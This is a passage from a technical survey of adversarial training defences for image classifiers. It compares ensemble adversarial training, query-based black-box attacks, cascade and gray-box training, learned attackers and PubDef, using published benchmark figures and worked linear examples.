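Ensemble-trained models remain common test targets, as these papers from 2025 and 2026 show, but the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) includes none of the three models among its five named defences. One of the five is HGD, the denoising method that won the 2017 competition, and two of its four classifiers were ensemble-trained.

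### Attacks on models trained with multi-step attacks

Across seven combinations of attack and source model in the table, the attack success rate stays between 37.8% and 43.5% on the multi-step model (AT), but ranges from 23.2% to 89.7% on IRv2-adv-ens. Some of AT's roughly 40% is probably ordinary error, since multi-step training lowers accuracy on clean images and Liang and colleagues count mistakes on clean images as successful attacks. IRv2-adv-ens did better than AT against some of the attacks from ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, but the highest success rate against it was more than twice the highest against AT.

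The inner maximisation covers every perturbation within the budget, including transferred ones, so a model with a low worst-case loss resists them whichever source they come from. Multi-step training aims at that worst case, while ensemble adversarial training lowers the loss only for one-step attacks from a few sources. Multi-step training protects only up to the budget used in training, so a larger perturbation can still fool the model.

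*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested 13 attacks that don't need the target's parameters against eight defences on ImageNet. Some use only transfer and others also query the target. The budget was 4/255, a quarter of the one in the tests above. One attack, LGV, which uses many slightly different versions of a source model, succeeded 87.39% of the time on an ordinary model and 2.17% of the time on a model with adversarial training from 2020.

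Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful when it changes the model's prediction, so mistakes on clean images don't raise the rate. They conclude that simple adversarial training is enough against most advanced attacks of this kind. They also criticise earlier studies for using large budgets, small models and weak defences, which made the attacks look stronger than they were. That criticism applies to the success rates on ensemble-trained models, which come from tests with a 16/255 budget on defences designed in 2017.

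Attackers can also benefit from multi-step models. When Djilani and colleagues used robust models as sources, success rates rose by an average of 6.49 percentage points across attacks and targets. Against the most robust models, the success rate of BASES, an attack that combines several source models with queries to the target, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

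## Why do these models fail when the attacker can see or query them?

In ensemble adversarial training, most of the training attacks come from other networks. An attacker who has the trained model's parameters can compute a perturbation for that specific model, and the protection then almost disappears. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reports that an ensemble-trained Inception v3 kept 1.3% accuracy under white-box attacks, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary Inception v3. In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) fooled an ensemble-trained model without its parameters, by sending it images and reading its output scores. The attack succeeded on 97.4% of the images the model had classified correctly.

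### Two models that a stored attack cannot tell apart

For example, a classifier might take two numbers and output "positive" when its score, w·x, is above zero. The input is x = (1, 0.3), its true label is positive, and an attacker may change each number by up to ε = 0.5. The developer has stored one attack on this input, (0.5, −0.2), computed on a fixed source model. Both of that model's weights are positive, so lowering both numbers by 0.5 reduces its score the most.

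| Weights of the new model | Score on the clean input | Score on the stored attack | Worst input for this model | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.7 | 0.7 | (0.5, 0.8) | −0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 |

Both models classify the clean input and the stored attack correctly. The stored attack doesn't change the score of the model with weights (1, −1), because it lowers both numbers by the same amount. But that model fails when the attacker lowers the first number and raises the second. The model with weights (1, 0) ignores the second number, so no allowed change brings its score below 0.5.

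For any linear model, the lowest score within the budget is:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} w\cdot(x+\delta)=w\cdot x-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For weights (1, −1) the formula gives 0.7 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.3, and for (1, 0) it gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The formula uses the weights of the model under attack, whereas the stored attack depends only on the weights of the source model.

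Comparing losses as well as right and wrong answers doesn't help here. With the usual loss for a score s, log(1 + e⁻ˢ), the vulnerable model has a loss of 0.40 on the stored attack and the robust model has 0.47, so training on the stored attack alone favours the vulnerable model. Averaging in the clean input makes the losses almost equal, at 0.40 and 0.39. If the developer recomputes the attack on each model, the losses on the attacked input are 0.85 and 0.47, and training favours the robust model.

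Models trained on precomputed attacks can fail even without gradient masking. A linear model's gradient gives the exact worst-case perturbation, so an attacker with the parameters would find the failure in one step. The developer misses it because the stored attack was computed from a different model's gradient.

More stored attacks would help in this example. The worst perturbation for a linear model moves each number up or down by the full ε, and two numbers allow only four such combinations. Four stored attacks would be enough to reveal any linear model that fails on this input. An Inception v3 input has 268,203 values, which allow 2²⁶⁸²⁰³ combinations, and each static source supplies one of them per image.

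Ensemble adversarial training also takes a third or a quarter of its attacks from the model being trained. In a linear model, these attacks would be enough to rule out the weights (1, −1), because FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation exactly. In a deep network, a one-step attack can miss the worst case, and the model can still learn to weaken the attack. So neither these attacks nor those from the fixed models reliably test the model on the perturbations that a white-box attacker would find.

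### White-box results

Tramèr and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who knows the model's architecture, parameters, training data, training algorithm and the random choices made during training. They call resistance to this attacker the stronger kind of security and what developers would ideally want. They aimed instead for resistance to transfer attacks, which they considered a reasonable and more achievable goal for deployed systems.

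"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" acknowledges that its models do not withstand white-box attacks with Iter-LL, the multi-step version of Step-LL, or with R+Step-LL, which takes a random step first. It omits the error rates but describes them as similar to those of v3-adv, which misclassified 64.8% of R+Step-LL images and nearly all multi-step ones.

Even under plain Step-LL, v3-adv-ens4 had a higher error rate than v3-adv (43.3% compared with 26.6%) and a higher top-5 error rate (19.4% compared with 9.0%). Tramèr and colleagues call this a large loss of white-box robustness for a minor gain against transferred attacks.

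*Adversarial Logit Pairing* reports the missing multi-step results. It tested eight attacks at budgets up to 16/255, four with one gradient step and four with up to ten. Each attack targeted a specific wrong label, either a random one or the least likely one. The table gives each model's accuracy under the attack that reduced it most.

| Training method | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
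| Ordinary training | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| One-step attacks on the model itself | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| Multi-step attacks on the model itself | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| Multi-step attacks with logit pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% |

Against an attacker with the parameters, ensemble adversarial training gave a top-1 accuracy of 1.3%, only 0.6 points higher than no defence. The same paper gives 66.6% as the accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues had reported under transferred attacks, which matches the figure for v3-adv-ens4. An attacker with the parameters could therefore remove almost all of the accuracy found in the earlier test. Accuracy may be even lower than 1.3% against an attacker who accepts any wrong label, who has more ways to succeed than one who needs a particular label.

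Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow helped write both this paper and the one that introduced ensemble adversarial training, so the test was not independent, although the result counted against their earlier work. The released IRv2-adv-ens also did badly in the 2017 competition, keeping only 1.9% accuracy under the most effective attack against it.

The logit pairing result in the last row of the table did not hold up against a stronger attack. Logit pairing adds a penalty during training when the network's raw output scores for a clean image and its attacked copy differ. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a network trained this way under the same rules and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack may find perturbations that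 the first one missed. The low figures in the table are therefore more reliable than the high one, since a stronger attack could only reduce them further.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), who had no part in the original work, tested an ensemble-trained Inception v3 and seven other ImageNet models on 1,000 randomly chosen images in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*. Under white-box attacks, the best model by a clear margin was a ResNet-152 that Xie and co-authors (2019) had trained on multi-step attacks. Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet against the perturbation budget because the ranking of two defences can change with the budget. On CIFAR-10, for example, one multi-step model beat another at ε = 0.05 and lost to it at ε = 0.15.

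Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, but left out ensemble adversarial training because its designers claimed only resistance to transfer attacks. Seven of the nine white-box defences they tested relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. They could not break the multi-step training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 0.031.

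### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker without the parameters can still measure how the target's loss changes when the image changes. For a small step δ in a direction v, the slope of the loss is approximately:

$$\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot v\;\approx\;\frac{L(x+\delta v,\,y)-L(x,\,y)}{\delta}$$

In the two-number example, suppose the attacker can read the score of the model with weights (1, −1). The clean input scores 0.7. Raising the first number by 0.01 gives 0.71, and raising the second by 0.01 gives 0.69. After three queries the attacker knows that the score rises with the first number and falls with the second, and can build the input (0.5, 0.8) that fools the model without needing a source model.

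Measuring each value of the gradient separately takes too many queries on real images. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) calculated in *Prior Convictions* that one full gradient of Inception v3 would take 268,204 queries. They also found that an attack can succeed with a much less accurate gradient. In one test, they set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random, so about 60% were right. One step using these signs, at ε = 0.05, fooled the classifier on more than 60% of images.

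NES, short for natural evolution strategies, gets such a rough estimate by sampling. It draws q random directions uᵢ, queries the target a small distance σ to either side of the image along each of them, and averages the directions in proportion to the change in loss:

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i,\,y)-L(x-\sigma u_i,\,y)}{2\sigma}\;u_i$$

The attacker then uses ĝ in place of the true gradient in a multi-step attack. Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES gives almost the same gradient estimate as least squares, which is the best available to an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient.

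Attackers know something about the gradient before they estimate it. Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Their attack, Bandits-TD, therefore carries its estimate over from one step to the next and gives nearby pixels the same value. When Yan and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, they used a 50 × 50 grid, which reduced the number of values to estimate from 268,203 to 7,500.

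The subspace attack of Yan and colleagues takes its search directions from other models, as a transfer attack does, and then uses queries to check them. Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker picks one of three ordinary ResNets at random and computes its gradient u at the current image, with random parts of the network switched off for variety.
2. The attacker sends the target two images, one shifted slightly along g + τu and one along g − τu, where g is the running estimate of the target's gradient and τ is a small number.
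3. If the first image has the higher loss, the attacker adds a multiple of u to g. If the second does, the attacker subtracts it.
4. The attacker moves the image one small step along the signs of g, within the budget, and stops once the target's answer is wrong.

A direction u that transfers badly is still useful in this attack. If the attacker learns from the two queries that moving along u lowers the target's loss, they move in the opposite direction.

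### Query attacks on the released model

Yan and colleagues tested all three attacks on a publicly released Inception v3 trained on Step-LL attacks from four models, which fits the description of v3-adv-ens4. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.05 (12.8/256), smaller than the 16/256 used in the model's training. They used only images that the model originally classified correctly, counted any wrong label as a success, and stopped after 10,000 queries per image. The query counts include only successful attacks.

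| Attack | Target | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Ordinary Inception v3 | 19.3% | 1,427 | 800 |
| NES | Ensemble-trained | 30.5% | 1,445 | 800 |
| Bandits-TD | Ordinary Inception v3 | 4.2% | 887 | 222 |
| Bandits-TD | Ensemble-trained | 3.2% | 931 | 270 |
| Subspace attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | 1.1% | 462 | 96 |
| Subspace attack | Ensemble-trained | 2.6% | 607 | 96 |

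Ensemble adversarial training made a clear difference only against NES, the weakest of the three attacks, whose failure rate rose by 11 percentage points. Bandits-TD failed one point less often on the ensemble-trained model than on the ordinary one, a difference that could be chance on 1,000 images. The subspace attack needed about 30% more queries on average, but its median stayed at 96, or 48 rounds of two queries each.

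v3-adv-ens4 classifies 75.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly. If the subspace attack fails on 2.6% of those images, the model's accuracy under attack is about 2%, close to the 1.3% in the white-box test.

Yan and colleagues trained the three ResNets without adversarial training, on 75,000 images that were not in the target's training set. The attacker therefore needed neither the target's training data nor a similar architecture.

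### Why queries undo the protection

Ensemble adversarial training protects a model only while attackers must use perturbations computed on another model. The training makes those perturbations less harmful, but the white-box results show that nearly every image still has harmful perturbations within the budget. An attacker who can query the model can search for them, because each answer contains information about the target.

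Tramèr and colleagues anticipated that an attacker who receives confidence scores could estimate the target's gradient and then use R+FGSM. They left it to later work to determine how well this attack scales.

Tests by Dong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 show that a transfer test can reveal little about a model. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255. The transferred attack was I-FGSM, computed on another robust network. The query attack, 𝒩Attack, learns a distribution of perturbations that tend to fool the target and may use up to 20,000 queries.

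| Training | Clean images | Transferred I-FGSM | Query attack | White-box I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Voting ensemble of three networks | 94.1% | 71.4% | 2.4% | 12.2% |
| Multi-step attacks | 87.3% | 70.2% | 48.6% | 48.3% |

Under transferred attacks, the undefended network and the network trained on multi-step attacks do almost equally well. The query attack separates them completely, as a recomputed attack separates the two models in the small example. It does about as much damage as the white-box attack, except on the voting ensemble, where it does much more. Athalye and colleagues list a query attack outperforming a white-box attack as one of the signs of gradient masking. A different source network would probably have hurt the undefended network more, so the tie in the transfer column depends partly on the choice of source.

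A defender could try to make queries less useful by returning only the predicted label, without scores. This stops the attack that Tramèr and colleagues described, but Dong and colleagues also tested attacks that need only the label. One of them, the Boundary attack, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and takes a random walk along the border between right and wrong answers.

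On ImageNet, Dong and colleagues found that the two defences that randomly change the input in most cases had higher accuracy under query attacks than the other models, including the ensemble-trained one. One of them resized and padded each image at random before passing it to an ordinary Inception v3. The random changes make the model's outputs noisy, so the attacker's gradient estimates become unreliable.

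Randomness does not remove the harmful perturbations, though. The runner-up in the 2017 competition placed a resizing defence in front of IRv2-adv-ens. Athalye and colleagues tested the same idea on a model without adversarial training, and reduced its accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031 by using gradients averaged over many random changes.

The last possibility is to give attackers no direct access to the model. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker may be unable to query a model that is part of a larger system, such as a self-driving car. Yan and colleagues note that long series of queries also cost money and can look suspicious, though their own attack uses a median of 96 queries, which is harder to notice. Even without queries, an attacker can still use the stronger transfer attacks from 2018 and later.

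### What replaced the method

In early 2018, ensemble adversarial training still looked better than the obvious alternative, training on multi-step attacks, to a developer concerned only with transferred attacks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, the first trial of multi-step training on ImageNet, the multi-step model without logit pairing had 3.9% accuracy under white-box attacks and 36.5% under transferred ones. The ensemble-trained model had 47.1% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack in that paper, which came from the logit-pairing network.

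Xie and co-authors changed this in 2019 with the ResNet-152 that performed best in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. They trained it on multi-step attacks with a budget of 16/255 and added layers that remove noise from the network's internal values. In their April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues called the white-box robustness of models like this one "plausible and non-negligible".

This robustness lowers accuracy on clean images. On the 1,000 images used by Dong and colleagues, the model by Xie and co-authors classified 64.3% correctly, the ensemble-trained Inception v3 73.5%, and the ordinary Inception v3 78.0%. Some of the difference may come from architecture rather than training.

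Wong and colleagues reduced the training time in 2020 by repairing one-step training, the method whose failure had motivated ensemble adversarial training. Their method uses no static source models. Tramèr and colleagues, whose own attempt with R+FGSM had failed on MNIST, called this success surprising and credited it to well-tuned step sizes and early stopping. Early stopping fits the degenerate-solution explanation, since a developer who stops before the model learns to weaken its own attacks can keep the robust version.

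A third line of work develops certified defences, which use proofs instead of tests to guarantee that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues reported in a note later added to their paper that Cohen and co-authors had scaled a certified defence to ImageNet in 2019.

Developers now compare such models under a common attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks. In a large earlier study, AutoAttack was stronger than almost all of the tests in the original papers. With a standard attack, an overestimate like the 27.9% for logit pairing is less likely to stand until someone writes a better attack.

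Two accuracy figures are comparable only if they were measured with the same perturbation budget. Xie and co-authors trained against perturbations of up to 16/255, while Wong and colleagues reported 43% accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255. That result doesn't show how the model from Wong and colleagues would do in the tests that defeated the ensemble-trained models.

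## Which source models should the defender train against?

Training on transferred attacks can still make sense for a developer who keeps the model's parameters secret and has another way to stop long series of queries, but the developer has to choose the source models. Tramèr and colleagues used two or three ordinary networks. Later researchers tried an already defended network, earlier versions of the network in training, an attacker that learns alongside the classifier, and a small set of public models trained in different ways. In most of these experiments, the classifier did worst against attacks from a kind of model left out of its training.

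### A source that already has a defence

Cascade adversarial training takes its stored attacks from a defended network. The idea came from a transfer test in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, which used 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, some trained normally and others on their own Step-LL attacks. The source and target networks had different random initializations. The table gives the target's accuracy at ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

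| Target | One-step attack, ordinary source | One-step attack, defended source | Multi-step attack, ordinary source | Multi-step attack, defended source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.2% | 31.6% | 2.7% | 60.1% |
| Defended | 66.7% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.5% |

One-step images from the defended source were weaker against both targets than those from the ordinary source, consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' ImageNet results. Multi-step images from the defended source did little harm to the ordinary network but cut the defended network's accuracy to 28.5%, about half its accuracy under multi-step images from an ordinary source. Perturbations computed on two defended networks also resembled each other. A developer who trains only on attacks from ordinary networks therefore misses the transferred attacks that hurt a defended model most.

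Cascade training has three stages:

1. The developer trains one network on its own one-step attacks.
2. The developer runs I-FGSM on that network for the CIFAR-10 training images, at every whole-number ε from 1 to 16.
3. The developer trains a second network from scratch on these images, mixed with Step-LL images computed on the second network itself.

The second network starts from the same random parameters as the first, because the perturbations of two deep networks are more similar when they share a starting point. An optional penalty called pivot loss pulls the network's internal representation of an attacked image toward its representation of the clean image.

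The next table compares 110-layer networks. Ensemble adversarial training used two ordinary ResNets as static sources. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and its column counts how many of 100 test images needed a perturbation larger than ε = 4. The last column gives the lowest accuracy across seven sets of transferred I-FGSM images at ε = 16.

| Training | White-box I-FGSM, ε = 2 | White-box I-FGSM, ε = 4 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 4 | Worst transferred attack |
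|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own one-step attacks | 59.4% | 9.2% | 4 of 100 | 27.9% |
| Ensemble | 63.5% | 21.1% | 6 of 100 | 54.7% |
| Cascade | 69.3% | 33.4% | 5 of 100 | 56.4% |
| Ensemble with penalty | 66.8% | 38.3% | 16 of 100 | 67.7% |
| Cascade with penalty | 73.5% | 42.5% | 15 of 100 | 63.9% |

Training on stored attacks from a defended network helped against white-box I-FGSM, the attack that had produced them, but not against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Against transferred attacks, cascade training was 1.7 points better than ensemble training without the penalty and 3.8 points worse with it.

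Without the penalty, the two methods were also weakest against different sources. The cascade network did worst against images from an ordinary network, a kind of source it had never trained on. The ensemble-trained network, which had trained on ordinary sources, did worst against images from another ensemble-trained network. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* suggests storing attacks from both kinds of source, but does not test this.

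Athalye and colleagues reviewed cascade training in 2018 and could not reduce its claimed accuracy, because the claim already rested on a strong attack. They reported 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, compared with over 70% for multi-step training at the same budget. That budget is just under 4 on the 0–255 scale. At 4, the table shows 15 of 100 images classified correctly with cascade training and 16 with ensemble training. A white-box attacker therefore defeats the cascade network on most images too.

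### Earlier versions of the same network

Each fixed source model in ensemble adversarial training needs its own full training run. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) avoids this by using saved copies of the network being trained as sources. The method saves a copy each time the training loss falls by another 0.2, and stops saving once the loss is below 0.5. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives a loss of about 2.3, this yields roughly ten copies. Each batch contains clean images, FGSM images from the current network and FGSM images from one saved copy. The method switches to the next copy every quarter of an epoch.

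A saved copy of the model being trained stays fixed, so later training can't weaken its attacks. The developer also doesn't have to train another network first. But the copies don't exist before training starts, so the developer can't compute the attacks in advance.

Vivek and colleagues also changed the test, attacking each finished network with adversarial images made from copies saved after every epoch and reporting the lowest accuracy. Networks trained on their own FGSM attacks did badly against images from early copies, even when they resisted images from the final one. The table gives this lowest accuracy, and for ensemble adversarial training it shows the best result among three sets of source models.

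| Training | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own FGSM attacks | 44.0% | 18.6% | 56.1% | 22.9% |
| Ensemble | 37.4% | 16.0% | 56.1% | 34.8% |
| Gray-box | 65.4% | 67.4% | 79.3% | 60.8% |

These results probably make gray-box training look better than it is. The test attacks come from the same kind of source that the method trains on, and all of them use one step. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.4% when the budget doubled, which is a warning sign of gradient masking that v3-adv had also shown. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble-trained network was also a ResNet-34 rather than a ResNet-18. Without multi-step tests, the table is only weak evidence that gray-box training makes a network robust.

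### An attacker that learns during training

The attacks from a fixed source never adapt to the classifier's remaining weaknesses. A third option is a second network whose only job is to produce damaging perturbations, trained at the same time as the classifier. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, built one and compared it with a fixed set of attacks. Their objective is:

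$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\sum_{i}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\,L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\varepsilon\,G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)\Big]$$

The generator G, with parameters φ, takes an image and returns a perturbation whose values lie between −1 and 1, so multiplying it by ε keeps it within the budget. The weight λ, set to 1, balances clean and attacked images. The classifier tended to overpower the generator, as Tramèr and colleagues had predicted for this kind of training, so the generator took five gradient steps on each batch. An extra term in the classifier's update kept the two networks from oscillating.

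The rival classifier was trained on clean images plus FGSM, Step-LL and PGD images from a single undefended network. This is a simplified version of ensemble adversarial training, with one fixed source model and no attacks generated on the classifier itself.

Wang and Yu then retrained three networks from new random starts, one with ordinary training, one with multi-step training and one with the learned attacker. They computed FGSM and PGD images on each, which gave six transferred attacks. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10.

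| Data and budget | Worst transferred, fixed set | Worst transferred, learned attacker | White-box PGD, fixed set | White-box PGD, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.1% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 87.1% |
| SVHN, 0.05 | 54.8% | 57.5% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/256 | 67.4% | 66.7% | 11.4% | 44.3% |

On MNIST, training with the learned attacker worked better than training with the fixed set in every comparison. On the other two datasets, the fixed set worked better against all the images from the ordinary network and from the network trained with a learned attacker, while the learned attacker worked better against all the images from the multi-step network. Wang and Yu write that there is "no definitive conclusion" about which approach is better against black-box attacks.

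The comparison is also slightly biased against training with the learned attacker. Wang and Yu found that the most damaging transferred images usually come from a network trained in the same way as the target. Their test included such a network for the classifier trained with the learned attacker, but not for the classifier trained on the fixed set.

The learned attacker's advantage is much clearer under white-box PGD, although a ten-step attack may overstate the robustness of both defences. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the transferred attack that was most effective against the fixed-set defence came from the multi-step network, while the fixed set's only source was an ordinary network.

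### PubDef and the public-model attacker

In *PUBDEF*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) started from the models an attacker is likely to have. Their attacker can download every public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a network, see the target's parameters or run a query attack. The developer uses other defenses against query attacks, such as returning only the label, limiting the number of requests and watching for suspicious sequences of requests.

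Under these assumptions, the attacker chooses from a finite list of pairs, each combining one public model with one attack method. Sitawarin and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker picks a pair and the developer picks a classifier. In a small version, they trained four classifiers, each against PGD images from a different public model. If the developer chooses among these at random and both sides play as well as possible, average accuracy is 73.0%. A single classifier trained on all four sets of images did much better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against the four attacks.

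PubDef therefore trains one classifier on a weighted mixture of attacks:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\sum_{i}\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x^{adv}_{i}),y\big)\Big]$$

Here xᵢ is the image attacked with the i-th pair, and πᵢ is that pair's weight. Because the public models are fixed, training cannot weaken these attacks. Unlike Tramèr and colleagues, Sitawarin and colleagues use no attacks from the classifier itself, and their attacks take ten steps rather than one.

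Training on every public model would take too much computing time, so the developer has to choose a few. Sitawarin and colleagues sorted public models by architecture, data and training method, and found that the training method mattered most. They use four groups:

- models with ordinary training;
- models trained to resist small changes to each pixel, the limit used everywhere else here (written ℓ∞);
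- models trained to resist a small total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes (written ℓ2);
- models trained to cope with corruption such as noise or blur.

The developer starts with one model from each group, choosing the most robust model of each defended kind and any ordinary model. The developer then measures accuracy under attacks from all the public models, and replaces a chosen model if another in its group is a more damaging source. This led to no replacements on CIFAR-10 and one each on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The developer uses only three sources for each of those last two datasets, because few public models for them resist ℓ2 changes.

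The test used 24 public models, half ordinary and half robust, and 11 attack methods, for a total of 264 attacks. The methods included the momentum, random-resizing and shift-averaging attacks that had defeated the ensemble-trained models. The table gives accuracy under the most successful of the 264. The baseline is the best adversarially trained model on RobustBench with the same architecture.

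| Dataset | Measure | No defence | Best adversarially trained model | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacked | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attacked | 0.0% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Clean | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | Attacked | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

On ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy under the strongest attack was 63.0%, the same as the baseline's with no attack. That version of PubDef gives more weight to the attacks with the highest current loss. With equal weights, accuracy under the strongest attack is 62.3%, which Sitawarin and colleagues round to 62% in their summary, and clean accuracy is 78.5%. Drawing one attack at random for each batch gave 58.6% under the strongest attack.

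The 26-point lead on ImageNet may overstate PubDef's advantage. The baseline is a ResNet-50 from Salman and co-authors (2020), and the 24 public source models include a ResNet-50 from the same work. The CIFAR-100 baseline also seems to be among its sources. If Sitawarin and colleagues attacked each baseline with images computed on that same model, then 36.2% and 32.8% are white-box results, and a private model trained by the same recipe would do better against transferred attacks. Their threat model places the target outside the set of public models, but they don't mention removing the baseline from the source list. The CIFAR-10 baseline is not among the sources, and PubDef leads by 20 points there. Its advantage in clean accuracy doesn't depend on the attacks.

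Sitawarin and colleagues also trained a classifier to have gradients unlike those of the public models, instead of training it on their attacks, so that attacks would not transfer. On CIFAR-10 this classifier kept 49.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with PubDef's 88.6%. They describe ensemble adversarial training as a related method but give no results for it, so it is unclear from their experiments how much of the gain comes from better sources and how much from multi-step attacks.

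### Why three or four sources can be enough

PubDef's ImageNet model trained on three of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy was 70.6% against attacks of the kind it had trained on and 63.0% against the strongest of the 264. On CIFAR-10 the gap was only 1.7 points. Using 8, 12 or all 24 public models as sources raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack by about 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

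The choice of source models matters far more than their number. On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues left out one group of source models at a time and measured accuracy under the strongest attack.

| Sources used in training | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|
| One from each of the four groups | 88.6% |
| No ordinary model | 83.4% |
| No ℓ∞-robust model | 80.6% |
| No ℓ2-robust model | 60.1% |
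| No corruption-robust model | 56.9% |

In every case the strongest attack came from the missing group. Randomly chosen sources also did worse, with 77.3% on average for one random model per group and 62.9% when models were drawn regardless of group.

Protection carries over between groups, but only in some directions. A classifier trained against a single ℓ2-robust source kept over 80% accuracy against attacks from the ℓ∞ group, while one trained against an ℓ∞-robust source gained little protection from ℓ2 sources. Training against a corruption-robust source gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from ordinary sources. This explains why the defender loses so little by leaving out the ordinary model, the only kind of static source Tramèr and colleagues used in their experiments.

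Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that the 264 perturbations of an image occupy only a small part of the space of allowed changes. They can span at most 264 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 dimensions captured 90% of the variation among perturbations within each of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 groups. The average cosine similarity between two perturbations was 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group, 0.24 within the ℓ2 group and 0.17 between the two groups. A classifier that learns to ignore a few of these directions is then partly protected against the others. The same training gives no protection against a white-box attacker because that attacker can use any direction.

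This explanation is weakest for ordinary models. The similarity within that group is only 0.04, and Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements do not explain why training against one ordinary model protects against eleven others. They suggest the ordinary group is more varied because it has more models than the others.

An attacker can also combine source models. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles of four public models and ran all 11 attack methods on each. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of these ensemble attacks, so they did less damage than the best attack from a single model. The test did not include the later attacks that draw on twenty source models, which were so effective against v3-adv-ens4 and IRv2-adv-ens.

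### Attacks made once

PubDef computes its training attacks before training starts and never refreshes them. For each training image and each source model, the developer runs ten-step PGD from four random starting points and stores the results. The training program then draws one of the four versions each time it uses the image, to keep the classifier from memorising a single perturbation. Using one version instead of four lowered accuracy under attack by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet, while using eight raised it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.

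Random crops misalign stored perturbations with the image. To handle this, the developer crops and flips each image before attacking it, stores the attacked crop, and crops it again during training. On ImageNet the second crop must not shrink the image too much, because the first has already rescaled it. The second rescaling probably weakens the stored perturbations somewhat, but the finished model still resisted fresh attacks that had not gone through it.

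Sitawarin and colleagues estimate the total training time as:

$$16T+0.2\,N\,T$$

T is the time for one epoch of multi-step adversarial training, or about ten passes over the data, and N is the number of epochs. The first term is the time to make the attacks, which is done once. Four sources, four versions and ten steps take 160 passes per image, or 16T. The second term is the training time. Each epoch takes one pass for clean images and one for attacked images, or 0.2T. With 50 epochs the total is 26T, compared with 50T for multi-step training.

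That estimate assumes four sources and one randomly drawn attack per batch, whereas the best ImageNet models used three sources and trained on all three attacks in each batch. With that setup, making the attacks would take 12T and each epoch would take four passes instead of two, for a total of about 32T. Storing one version of each attack instead of four would cut the total to about 23T. Even 32T is a real saving. In the one-step case, by contrast, the longer training of the ensemble-trained Inception models cancelled what precomputing would have saved. The public source models are also free to download, and a developer who trains several classifiers can use the same stored attacks for all of them.

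### Outside PubDef's assumptions

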